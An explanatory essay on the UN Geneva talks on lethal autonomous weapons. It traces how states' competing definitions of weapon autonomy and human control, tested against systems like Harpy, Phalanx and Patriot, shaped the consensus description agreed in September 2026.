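# Defining autonomy and human control: the autonomous weapons talks and what they teach about writing AI rules

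## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva under a treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss whether such weapons need their own rules. They call the subject lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. In September 2026 the convention's 128 parties agreed for the first time on a description of these weapons, but they have not agreed to negotiate a treaty about them. A conference in November 2026 only extended the work of drafting rules to 2028, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

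Weapons of this kind are much older than the talks. The Israeli company IAI makes Harpy, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and hunts radars. A crew sends it towards an area, where it circles until its sensor picks up an enemy radar's emissions. It then dives and destroys both the radar and itself. In its sales brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), IAI writes that Harpy "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys" its targets, calls it "fully autonomous" and credits it with over 40 years of operational experience. On its website, IAI adds that a crew can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is.

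Suppose a drafter had to write a rule that either covers Harpy or deliberately excludes it. People choose to launch it and choose the area, and engineers decided long ago that it would attack radars. The machine determines which radar it attacks, where and when. The drafter therefore has to say whether choosing a type of target counts as choosing the target. If the rule covers Harpy, it must also state what the crew has to do, for example whether setting an area and a time limit is enough or whether someone must be able to call the aircraft back. The crew can't know which radar it will find, so the rule also needs a standard for how well they must foresee the result. The text could be a binding treaty, a political declaration or a manual of good practice, which are very different things for a government to sign.

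### The convention and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW on 10 October 1980 and it entered into force in 1983, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It aims to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions. The prohibitions are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

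States join each of the convention's protocols separately. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the convention, 121 to the protocol on fragments and 99 to the one on unexploded munitions. Any party may propose a new protocol at any time, so a protocol is the obvious place for a binding rule on autonomous weapons. Eleven states proposed a "Draft Protocol VI" in 2022, which appears among the working papers in the *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The parties have acted early in the past, banning blinding lasers in 1995 before anyone had used them.

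The obstacle is that the parties, by long practice, adopt a text only if nobody objects. The convention does not spell this out. Its article on new protocols avoids the word "consensus" and has states adopt them "in the same manner as this Convention", as the blog Disarmament Insight (2011) pointed out. The rules of procedure allow votes on some procedural matters, but one state can block any decision of substance. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) criticized this after a few countries had blocked the rest.

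States sometimes object before a meeting has properly started. In November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted observers' participation, so the annual meeting had to run informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

Consensus, however, requires less than unanimity. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper from the UN disarmament office, Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain that a state joins a consensus by making no formal objection, even if it dislikes parts of the text and puts its reservations on record. For example, according to the UN transcript of 4 September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said the country was ready to join consensus on the group's report, but also restated its position that the work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.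 Adopting a text by consensus therefore shows that no government was willing to block it, which is worth something but much less than 128 endorsements.

Ebo and Prizeman record the complaint, pressed by Mexico in particular, that consensus has become a "de facto" veto. They also give the case for consensus, which is that disarmament affects national security and many governments think only rules accepted by everyone will be credible and carried out. This argument has some force for autonomous weapons, because a rule would have to change the conduct of the states with the most advanced armed forces, and those states are parties to the CCW.

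### What the law of war already requires

Nobody at the Geneva talks disputes that humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to all weapons. Three of its duties come up constantly. *Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precaution* requires those who plan and decide on attacks to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties most fully. Some states, including Türkiye, have never joined that protocol, and governments dispute how much of it binds those states anyway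 as customary law.

Some of these duties are harder to meet with Harpy than others. Military radars are lawful targets, so distinction depends largely on whether the sensor can tell them from other radars, such as a civilian airport's. Proportionality is harder. The harm depends on who is near the radar when the warhead explodes, and a crew that doesn't know where the radar is has to judge proportionality for a whole area and for as long as the aircraft can circle. Cancelling the attack when something changes requires a person who is watching and can still intervene.

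States split early on whether autonomous weapons call for new law. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's chapter on the 2019 meetings for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that Russia and the United States thought the weapons could improve compliance, for instance by making force more precise. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan thought the weapons would undermine it, and Brazil warned that they would dilute the idea of answering for one's choices. Many delegations put their hopes in legal reviews, the checks that Additional Protocol I requires of a state before it adopts a new weapon. Austria replied that each state runs these reviews at its own discretion, so they do nothing to create a common standard. That seems right as far as it goes, since two careful governments could review Harpy and reach opposite conclusions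 about how large an area is acceptable, and neither would have to tell the other.

Much of the drafting in Geneva has followed what delegates call the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Switzerland's delegate spoke of "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others" on 3 September 2026, in the transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The formula is popular partly because it leaves open what goes into the first tier. On a modest reading, states would prohibit only systems that nobody could use lawfully anyway, so the new text would mostly confirm existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, wants considerably more. In a working paper for the final session, ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous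 weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and would confine the others to objectives that are military by nature. That would allow attacks on an air-defence radar but not on a house that fighters are using, even though the house can be a lawful target under existing law. Harpy would therefore probably escape the ban and meet this condition of the second tier, while a drone that hunts individual soldiers would be illegal however accurate it was.

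### From informal meetings to an agreed text

The talks began in 2013, when the chair of the CCW's annual meeting was asked to convene an informal discussion among experts. The chronology in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such discussions, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In 2016 the parties created a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Despite its name, the group is a meeting of states. Every party may attend, and so may observer governments, international organisations and campaigners. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin note that the parties deliberately left the group's first mandate broad because, after three years of discussion, they still had very different ideas of what the problem was.

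The first substantial product of the talks was a set of eleven guiding principles, ten from 2018 and one added in 2019. The first principle is that humanitarian law continues to apply fully to all weapons. The second is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principle added in 2019 is that interaction between humans and machines should ensure that these weapons are used lawfully, though it "may take various forms" and happen at various stages of a weapon's life. Others cover a responsible chain of command, legal reviews, the risk of hacking or of terrorists acquiring the technology, and the need to avoid anthropomorphising the machines.

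The list includes a principle of human responsibility for states that wanted new rules and, for those that didn't, one about using the technology to *uphold* humanitarian law and another that the talks should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomy. It does not define an autonomous weapon or specify how much human involvement is enough, and the group affirmed it "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The CCW's annual meeting endorsed the principles in November 2019 but, as the Arms Control Association reported, could not agree to start work on a legal instrument.

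The process then stalled. The group failed to agree a substantive report for its 2020 work, and after three more sessions in 2021 it could not reach consensus on how to reflect its own deliberations. In December 2021 the Sixth Review Conference, one of the five-yearly meetings at which the parties can set a new direction, ended without progress. The Japan Times wrote that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any movement towards binding measures. The conference gave the group ten more days of meetings in 2022. That year, eight years into the talks, the parties agreed a short report whose central paragraph lists the proposals made, from binding instruments under the CCW to the view that "no further legal measures are needed".

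The 2023 report is more substantial. According to Digital Watch's summary, the group concluded that states must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law, and that they should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and train the operators. This is a modest version of the two-tier approach. In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one to work on the same text while postponing the question of its legal status.

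The group met for 30 days under this mandate, ten in each year from 2024 to 2026. From the second session of 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. The December 2025 version, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), opens with the usual caution that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The group reached consensus on a full, non-binding text on Friday 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed to stop the clock that day, a device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the agreement came so late that AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dated it to Saturday. The chair presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. In the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting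 Parties*, he listed a description of the weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability.

The UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, has also taken up the subject. On 6 November 2025 its disarmament committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the third year running, by 156 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The resolution asks the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". General Assembly resolutions are mostly recommendations, and this one is cautious even by that standard, so a vote for it doesn't mean a government is ready to sign a ban. In practice, the resolution matters as a reminder that treaty supporters could go elsewhere if the Geneva talks fail, although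 several delegations, including some that want a treaty, would prefer that they didn't.

### The camps

At that preparatory meeting in September 2026, when the new text was a week old, Austria called for negotiations to begin in November. Its delegate argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another mandate only for discussion would not settle what the last one had left open. The delegate also said the agreed text fell well below Austria's hopes, after a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute. South Africa also asked for a negotiating mandate, but inside the CCW, arguing that talks in several places at once would deepen the divisions. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat itself.

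At the other end, Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Its delegate agreed that human control matters for compliance with the law, but said each state should decide what form it takes and that autonomous weapons have large advantages which can reduce harm. India worried about stigmatising a technology and hampering legitimate research, said that states "inhabit different security realities", and favoured further deliberation. Lex International, a Geneva philanthropy, told AFP that the United States, Russia, India and Israel were among the main opponents of negotiations. The United States was more open in its statement than that suggests. It asked for more work on how existing law applies and for voluntary exchanges about national practice, but it also discussed what the group would need "to develop an instrument", including expert subgroups and a mandate of several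 years.

Many states hold positions between these two. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate and would also work towards any other mandate that everyone could accept. Japan and South Korea stressed the value of having the major states in the process, and Britain wanted a way forward that would have broad support and preserve the consensus just reached. None of the three called for a treaty. China asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate and said little else. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but is willing to combine it with political commitments.

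The camps disagree mostly about whether existing law is specific enough. If a commander can already work out from the three duties what to do with a weapon like Harpy, a treaty would add burdens and little protection, and the sensible course is to help armies apply the law they have. If the duties are too general to settle how large an area, how long a flight or how little supervision is acceptable, each army will set its own limits, and the most permissive ones may well spread. Self-interest also influences every side, since states that are building such weapons have more to lose from a ban than other states do.

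The most persistent campaigner outside governments is Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance whose members include Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. It wants a binding treaty that guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force, and it tracks how many states support one. By August 2026, it had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of the 128. Midway through the November conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument, a looser test than being ready to negotiate from the draft (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

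The dispute about new law has also affected the argument over definitions. A government that expects a definition to lead to prohibitions will want to know how many of its own weapons the definition covers. Russia, for example, argued in 2018 that the group should consider future systems and leave aside those already in operation. That would exclude Harpy, which has been in use for decades.

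## Choosing the property that makes a weapon autonomous

A rule on autonomous weapons has to start from some property that sets them apart from other weapons. Harpy picks out which radar to attack, but it doesn't learn from experience or understand why its crew wants the radar destroyed. Whether the rule covers Harpy depends on which of these abilities the drafter makes decisive. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), considers several candidate properties, among them learning, optimising, explainability and lethality.

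The United States advised the expert group not to choose a defining property. Its paper *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) pointed out that lawyers usually write a definition to serve a particular rule, and that the parties had not decided to make a rule. The United States preferred to list general characteristics without settling which weapons qualified. This position suited a government that did not want a new rule, but the point about definitions is correct. Governments that had a ban in mind mostly defined the weapons narrowly, while a government that attached lighter duties to the term could define it more broadly.

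### Understanding the commander's intent

The UK Ministry of Defence set the most demanding test in *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), which defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system perceives its surroundings, works out what would produce the result its commander wants, and chooses among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry contrasted it with an *automated* system, which responds to its sensors by following pre-defined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output.

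The ministry then made its test stricter, writing that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need the same understanding of a situation as a human. No unmanned aircraft in service or in development met this test. Future aircraft running very complex control rules would look autonomous, and people would call them that, but the ministry would still class them as automated. On this view, Harpy is automated. It isn't an unmanned aircraft by the ministry's definition either, because the definition excluded anything designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to be recovered.

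The UK Ministry of Defence kept the definition in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017). By then the ministry had tied it to the policy that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. It added that such systems did not exist and were "not likely to be for many years, if at all".

This is hard to apply as a legal test because nobody can inspect a weapon for understanding. Two engineers could watch the same aircraft abandon an attack when a bus arrives and disagree about whether it understood anything. The two British categories also leave a gap between them. A target recogniser trained on thousands of images fits badly under "automated" because it does not follow rules that a person wrote down and can read, and its output is not fully predictable. It isn't "autonomous" either, because it lacks a human's understanding of a situation.

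The test has also become harder to apply. Software can now take an instruction in ordinary language, plan how to carry it out and choose between alternatives, which is much of what the ministry thought might never exist. Philosophers may disagree for a long time about whether that counts as understanding, and a weapons rule shouldn't depend on the answer.

### Defining only the worst case

China took a different route to a narrow definition. In 2018 it proposed five criteria, which Lawfare, a US website on law and national security, quoted and described as very narrow:

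- the weapon is lethal
- no human intervenes in or controls it during the entire task
- nobody can terminate it once it has started
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the same five traits to define "unacceptable" systems. It suggested that states could prohibit weapons with all five, following the example of the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. Acceptable systems could be highly autonomous, provided they always stayed under human control, people could suspend them at any time and they complied with humanitarian law. Each state would decide how to regulate these systems.

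Requiring all five traits makes the prohibition easy to escape. A manufacturer can take a weapon out of the unacceptable class by adding a radio command that stops it, because that removes one trait. The fourth trait adds little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that strike without distinction, and few armies would want a machine that might kill their own soldiers. The fifth depends on when the learning happens. If engineers train a drone on combat footage and then freeze its software before delivery, the drone does not evolve in China's sense, however surprising its behaviour is.

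The 2022 split also leaves some weapons in neither class. One example is a loitering munition that attacks only radars and has no communications link after launch. It isn't in the unacceptable class because it discriminates between targets and doesn't learn, so it lacks two of the traits that class requires. It isn't in the acceptable class because nobody can suspend it after launch. China invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, but not to address this gap.

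France defined a fully autonomous lethal weapon as one that acts without human supervision and can change its task or operating rules beyond the limits that commanders set. It defined a partially autonomous weapon as one that may identify and attack targets by itself, but within a framework that commanders define and remain responsible for. France and seven other European countries, including Germany and Italy, built on this distinction in a working paper listed in the 2022 report of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts. They wanted to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the others.

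The French definition suits a two-tier rule better than the British one because it at least assigns every lethal weapon with some autonomy to a tier. It also tests the weapon's relationship with a commander rather than the machine's mental abilities. But almost any weapon has a commander who ordered its launch and set some limits. Harpy has one too, so it goes into the regulated tier. The prohibited tier contains weapons that an army would have deliberately cut off from its own orders.

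### Selecting and attacking a target

The US Department of Defense defined autonomous weapons in November 2012, before the Geneva talks began. Its Directive 3000.09 applies the term to a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. Such a weapon doesn't have to learn or understand anything, and it counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it.

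In its 2017 paper, the United States explained why it preferred to focus on functions. Under the law of war, how people use a rocket matters, but whether it burns solid or liquid fuel does not. The delegation thought the kind of algorithm inside a weapon was likewise legally irrelevant, and that what mattered was people's reliance on the machine to select and engage targets. It added that the Pentagon had drawn up its definitions after considering existing weapons, which helps explain why they fit real hardware better than Britain's do.

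The directive has a second category, *semi-autonomous* weapons, whose border with autonomous weapons is less clear than it looks. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as a person decides what it will hit. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, even those that lock on to a target only after launch. With these, the operator relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the selected target is the only one in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

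The same missile can therefore fall into either category depending on how the crew uses it. If they have seen a tank and time the launch so that the seeker turns on with that tank in view, the missile is semi-autonomous. If they fire it over a hill on the chance of finding tanks there, the missile selects the target. The wording also mixes a test of capability ("can select") with a test of purpose ("intended to only engage"). A drone that can choose targets, but whose owners plan to have an operator choose them, arguably meets both definitions.

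The US Department of Defense reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on 25 January 2023, and the definitions barely changed. In the text quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), "human-supervised" weapons became "operator-supervised" weapons. Garamone (2023) wrote in the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core was unchanged.

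A larger revision may follow. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition to cover the software that links sensors, targeting decisions and weapons. This is a fair challenge to a definition attached to a "weapon system", because a program in a command post could pick targets and pass them to ordinary artillery without making any of the guns autonomous.

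In 2016 the Red Cross proposed a definition much like the American one. *Off the Leash*, a study of autonomy in British military drones, quotes it as covering any weapon "with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Unlike the American directive, the Red Cross wording does not explicitly exclude mines, unguided munitions or unexploded ordnance.

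The Red Cross later added an explanation that helps a drafter decide whether Harpy's crew chose its target. According to the explanation, quoted in Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), the weapon triggers a strike itself when its sensors detect something that fits a generalised "target profile". The user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the exact time or place of the strike. Harpy's crew chose a profile, the emissions of an enemy radar, and left the rest to the aircraft. On this account, choosing a type of target doesn't count as choosing the target.

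### Why levels of autonomy did not help

An apparently easier solution is to rank weapons by how autonomous they are and draw a line on the scale. The most common scale describes a person's role in the weapon's decision loop. With a human *in* the loop, the machine proposes an attack and a person approves it. A human *on* the loop watches and can stop an attack that the machine would otherwise carry out. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation.

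Weapons that can switch modes are hard to classify by their level of human control. A Patriot air-defence battery can wait for its crew to approve each launch (a human in the loop), or fire by itself at what it classes as a threat unless the crew stops it (a human on the loop). It can switch between the two with no change to the hardware. A ban on one of these levels would therefore have to apply to a mode of operation, and inspectors could not check compliance by counting launchers.

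A single level of autonomy also combines functions that differ greatly in importance. An aircraft may take off, navigate and land by itself while a person fires every missile, whereas a mine cannot navigate but explodes without a human command. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence noted that any or none of an aircraft's functions might be automated and recommended specifying which ones. China likewise argued in 2022 that reconnaissance drones raise no humanitarian concern, however autonomous they are, because their autonomy is outside the chain of steps that leads to killing.

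The number of levels is arbitrary as well. In 2017 the United States argued against specifying levels of autonomy or types of machine reasoning, because engineers already used many different scales and new technology would keep disrupting them. Russia (2018) warned against hasty definitions that would lock in the current state of technology. Both governments had reasons to avoid a firm line, but they were right that a numbered scale would have made the law depend on a question engineers had not settled.

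Finally, asking whether a person is in the loop ignores what that person knows. An operator who has three seconds and a symbol on a screen is in the loop just as much as one who has watched a building for an hour. The answer also depends on which moment the drafter considers, since Harpy's crew is in the loop when it chooses the area but not when the aircraft dives.

A summary of the expert group's April 2018 session, published by the United Nations, recorded four broad approaches to characterising the weapons; the group had narrowed the question but had not agreed on an answer.

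### Five weapons under five definitions

The disagreement is easiest to see with specific weapons. A sensor-fused mine, as the term is used here, recognises a passing vehicle by its sound, vibration or heat and fires at it. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on warships that, in automatic mode, finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles. Patriot does a similar job on land, at much longer range, with interceptor missiles. Harpy represents the loitering munitions. The last case is an imagined swarm of armed drones that would divide targets among themselves and change their behaviour as they gained experience. For China and France, the table shows which weapons fall into the class to be prohibited.

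| Weapon | UK Ministry of Defence: understands intent | China: has all five traits | France: fully autonomous | United States: selects and engages | Red Cross: autonomy in critical functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-fused mine | No | No, doesn't learn | No | No, mines excluded by name | Yes |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | No | No, crew can stop it | No | Yes, as a supervised system | Yes |
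| Patriot, automatic mode | No | No, crew can stop it | No | Yes, as a supervised system | Yes |
| Harpy | No | No, doesn't learn | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learning swarm | Only with human-like understanding | Only if also unstoppable and indiscriminate | Only if it can exceed its commanders' limits | Yes | Yes |

A few of these entries are debatable. A French lawyer might worry about a mine that has been in the ground for ten years, since the officer who ordered it laid may have retired and nobody is supervising it. An Israeli lawyer might argue that "enemy radars in this valley" is a specific group of targets under the American definition, so Harpy's crew has selected them. I expect that argument to fail when the crew doesn't know whether the valley contains any radars, but the definition's wording doesn't rule it out.

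The first four weapons exist, but the British, Chinese and French tests exclude all of them. That suits other governments too. The British, American and Japanese navies carry Phalanx. Patriot protects American and German forces, among many others. Israel makes Harpy, and China bought it in the 1990s. The American definition covers three of the four weapons and omits one that the United States keeps in stock.

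Mines are a problem for the functional definitions. Article 36, a British disarmament group, accepts that mines fit the "select and engage" wording, but it did not object strongly when the expert group's 2024 draft excluded them, because other agreements already deal with mines. Leaving mines to those agreements is sensible, but nothing about how mines work justifies the exclusion.

Learning is a poor property to base the definition on. Only the imagined swarm learns, and the American and Red Cross definitions would cover it even if it didn't. Learning may make a weapon harder to predict, which is a good reason to impose extra duties on weapons that learn, but not to exclude all other weapons from the definition.

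### Did governments define away their own weapons?

Critics have accused Britain in particular of writing a definition that covers only weapons nobody has. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), Article 36 argued that the wording about higher-level intent defined autonomous weapons as something technologically infeasible for the foreseeable future. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee, Watts endorsed the criticisms that the definition set a very high and possibly unattainable bar and that it differed from those of many other states.

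The critics are plainly right about the effect. The ministry itself wrote in 2011 that no current aircraft qualified and in 2017 that such systems might never exist. Britain therefore gave up nothing at the time by promising not to develop them.

The motive for the definition is harder to establish. The 2011 note came out three years before the Geneva talks began and was meant to standardise the vocabulary of British officers. It criticised companies for calling their products autonomous when the military would not, and expressed concern that loose wording would confuse the public about how much control people had. This does not look like preparation for a treaty. The decision to keep the definition in 2017 is more suspicious. By then the talks were in their fourth year, and the ministry acknowledged that its definition differed from other states', as Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine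 note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* reported. The ministry also knew that British policy and its reading of international law depended on the word. In 2018 Article 36 noticed more flexibility in a newer ministry paper and credited this partly to pressure from Parliament. The ministry has since withdrawn the 2017 doctrine.

China wrote its criteria for the talks themselves, so the charge has more force in its case. On 13 April 2018 its delegation said it wanted a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and campaigners reported that the ban would cover only use. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) pointed out that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. The two announcements are compatible, which bothered the critics. China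 could develop swarms under a ban on use, and if the ban relied on the five criteria, it could probably use them too.

A narrow ban is still defensible, because governments give up a weapon more easily when they don't yet depend on it, as with blinding lasers. A ban that covers no weapons today could matter in fifteen years. But China's version would probably cover none then either, since so few armies would want a weapon with all five traits.

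The governments mainly reply that existing defensive systems are lawful and useful. China argued in 2022 that autonomy at some steps of an attack need not make it indiscriminate, and that general prohibitions or restrictions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. Phalanx is the best example of such a system. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds, which leaves little time for a sailor to approve each burst. The target is a missile over open water, usually with few civilians nearby, and the gun may save everyone on board, so a definition that led to a ban on Phalanx would be a bad one.

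But this is an argument about the ban, and the definition only determines which weapons the rule covers. A drafter can include Phalanx and then write duties it easily meets, such as keeping a crew who can switch it off. The Pentagon's directive does roughly this. It counts supervised defensive guns as autonomous weapons, then exempts those protecting crewed ships and bases from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons need. China's own 2022 paper partly follows this approach, since it proposed regulating acceptable systems that have far fewer than all five traits.

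The United States could define autonomous weapons broadly and call its own weapons autonomous because the label had few consequences. In 2023 Breaking Defense quoted an official as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Similarly, Britain could renounce autonomous weapons because it had none by its own definition. To judge how strict a proposal is, one has to read the definition together with the duties attached to it.

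Governments still have a reason to prefer the narrow definition. Under the consensus rule, a broad definition poses little immediate legal risk to the states it covers, but the political risk is larger. Once a state has agreed that its ships carry lethal autonomous weapons, campaigners can repeat that phrase to its parliament, and most voters won't read the exemptions.

By 2024 the talks had largely settled on the functional test. The chair's draft described a weapon that can select and engage a target without further intervention, and governments moved on to debating individual words. In 2025 they were still arguing over whether to add "identify" and whether to keep "lethal", according to RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies that observed the talks.

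## Drafting the description agreed in September 2026

Once the talks had settled on a functional test, the group had to word it so that none of the 128 parties would block it. The result is paragraph 25 of the group's final report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the paragraph's opening in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

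Three sub-paragraphs qualify this. Sub-paragraph (a) deals with people who choose targets in advance, (b) with attacks that injure or destroy without killing, and (c) with later changes to the description.

Nearly every phrase in the description replaced one that some government had refused. Much of the bargaining is on record because delegations spent most of 31 August 2026 discussing the paragraph in open session. However, the UN makes its transcripts by speech recognition and doesn't treat them as official.

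### Adding "identify"

The chair's draft of July 2024 described a weapon that can select and engage a target. Later drafts added "identify", at first as an alternative to selecting. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists further versions by the chair from March, May and September 2025. By 18 December 2025, the Group's rolling text required the system to "identify, select, and engage" a target, so identifying was no longer an alternative to selecting.

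Suppose a soldier identifies twenty vehicles on a screen as hostile, and a drone then selects which of them to attack and engages them. The drone is an autonomous weapon if the definition covers machines that identify or select targets, and then engage them, but arguably not if the machine must do all three. Italy defended the longer list because it wanted the term to imply autonomy in every critical function. Norway told the meeting of 31 August that accepting the longer list had been "a big concession", according to the United Nations transcript.

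The extra verb may also affect mines. The 2024 draft excluded them, and the December 2025 version doesn't mention them. A lawyer could still argue that a pressure-fused mine identifies nothing, because it reacts the same way to a soldier, a farmer or a cow. The argument is weaker for a sensor-fused mine, which recognises a vehicle before it fires.

South Africa wanted to go further and write "positively identify", hoping to make identification more certain and accountability easier. Norway agreed with the aim but objected to putting it in the description. Norway was right to object, because a weapon that often mistook buses for tanks would not "positively identify" its targets and so would escape the rules, although it is the weapon that most needs them. Accuracy should be a requirement for the weapons a rule covers, rather than a condition for being covered.

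### What "lethal" means

The December draft did not define "lethal". The word appeared in the weapons' name, and sub-paragraph B added that a LAWS used only to injure people or destroy objects was still a LAWS. Several governments thought this was not enough. The United States, India and Israel asked for the words "with lethal force" in the opening sentence. Russia preferred "causing death to a person", because the group's mandate was about lethal weapons and a description without that element would also cover attacks that only damaged infrastructure.

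Others saw no need for the addition. France and Austria pointed out that humanitarian law has no category of lethal weapons. Norway objected that, under Russia's wording, nobody could tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until someone had fired it and seen whether it killed anyone. Norway read "lethal" as describing, at most, what a weapon can do.

According to the United Nations transcript, the chair put "with lethal force" into the text that afternoon and said he needed it for consensus. Panama's delegate asked what would happen if an autonomous weapon attacked her and she lost a limb but survived. The chair replied that sub-paragraph (b) covered this case. When Austria objected that the term was uncommon in humanitarian law, the chair answered that the term was already used in criminal law for force likely to cause death or serious injury. Russia wanted lethality in the text but complained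 that international law did not define the phrase, and suggested "lethal consequences" instead.

The final text avoids "lethal force", and its opening now says "in a way that results in loss of life", which closely follows sub-paragraph (b). On its own, this wording could revive the problem Norway raised. But according to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that "is capable of" governs everything after it, "including the manner of engagement". The weapon must therefore be able to kill, but it doesn't have to kill anyone on a particular mission.

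Lethality therefore excludes very little. The description leaves out an aircraft that can only jam radios, but it covers Harpy even when Harpy destroys an unattended radar, because its warhead would also kill a crew standing next to the radar.

### Capability or purpose

A drafter can define a weapon by what it is able to do (a capability test) or by what its makers designed it to do (a purpose test). The draft used the word "can", which made the definition a capability test. Israel wanted to replace "can" with "is designed to". It argued that weapons law normally defines weapons by design because design reflects intended use, and that states had already agreed to such language elsewhere in the CCW. India also preferred "designed to" but said this was not a red line. It distinguished the phrase from "primarily designed to", which is used in the convention's protocol on incendiary weapons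 and had led to disputes.

China asked for that stricter formula, proposing to cover a system only if it "is designed primarily to cause death to persons". It gave the example of a device that marks or lights up targets on a battlefield, which might in extreme circumstances hit and kill someone. China thought a test based only on capability would cover such devices and distract the group from weapons whose main function is killing.

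This worry is reasonable, since almost any heavy object that falls from the sky can kill. But the device in the example would also have to identify, select and engage a target by itself, and a flare drifting down on a parachute does none of these. If a machine did find people or vehicles and steer itself into them, it shouldn't matter much that its makers called it a lamp.

The chair answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be very effective against tanks. Norway had argued that morning that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove", and that engineers design most weapons to produce a physical effect, which armies then use for various purposes. A test of intent to kill people would in practice limit the description to anti-personnel weapons. For example, China's wording would exclude Harpy, which IAI built to destroy radars.

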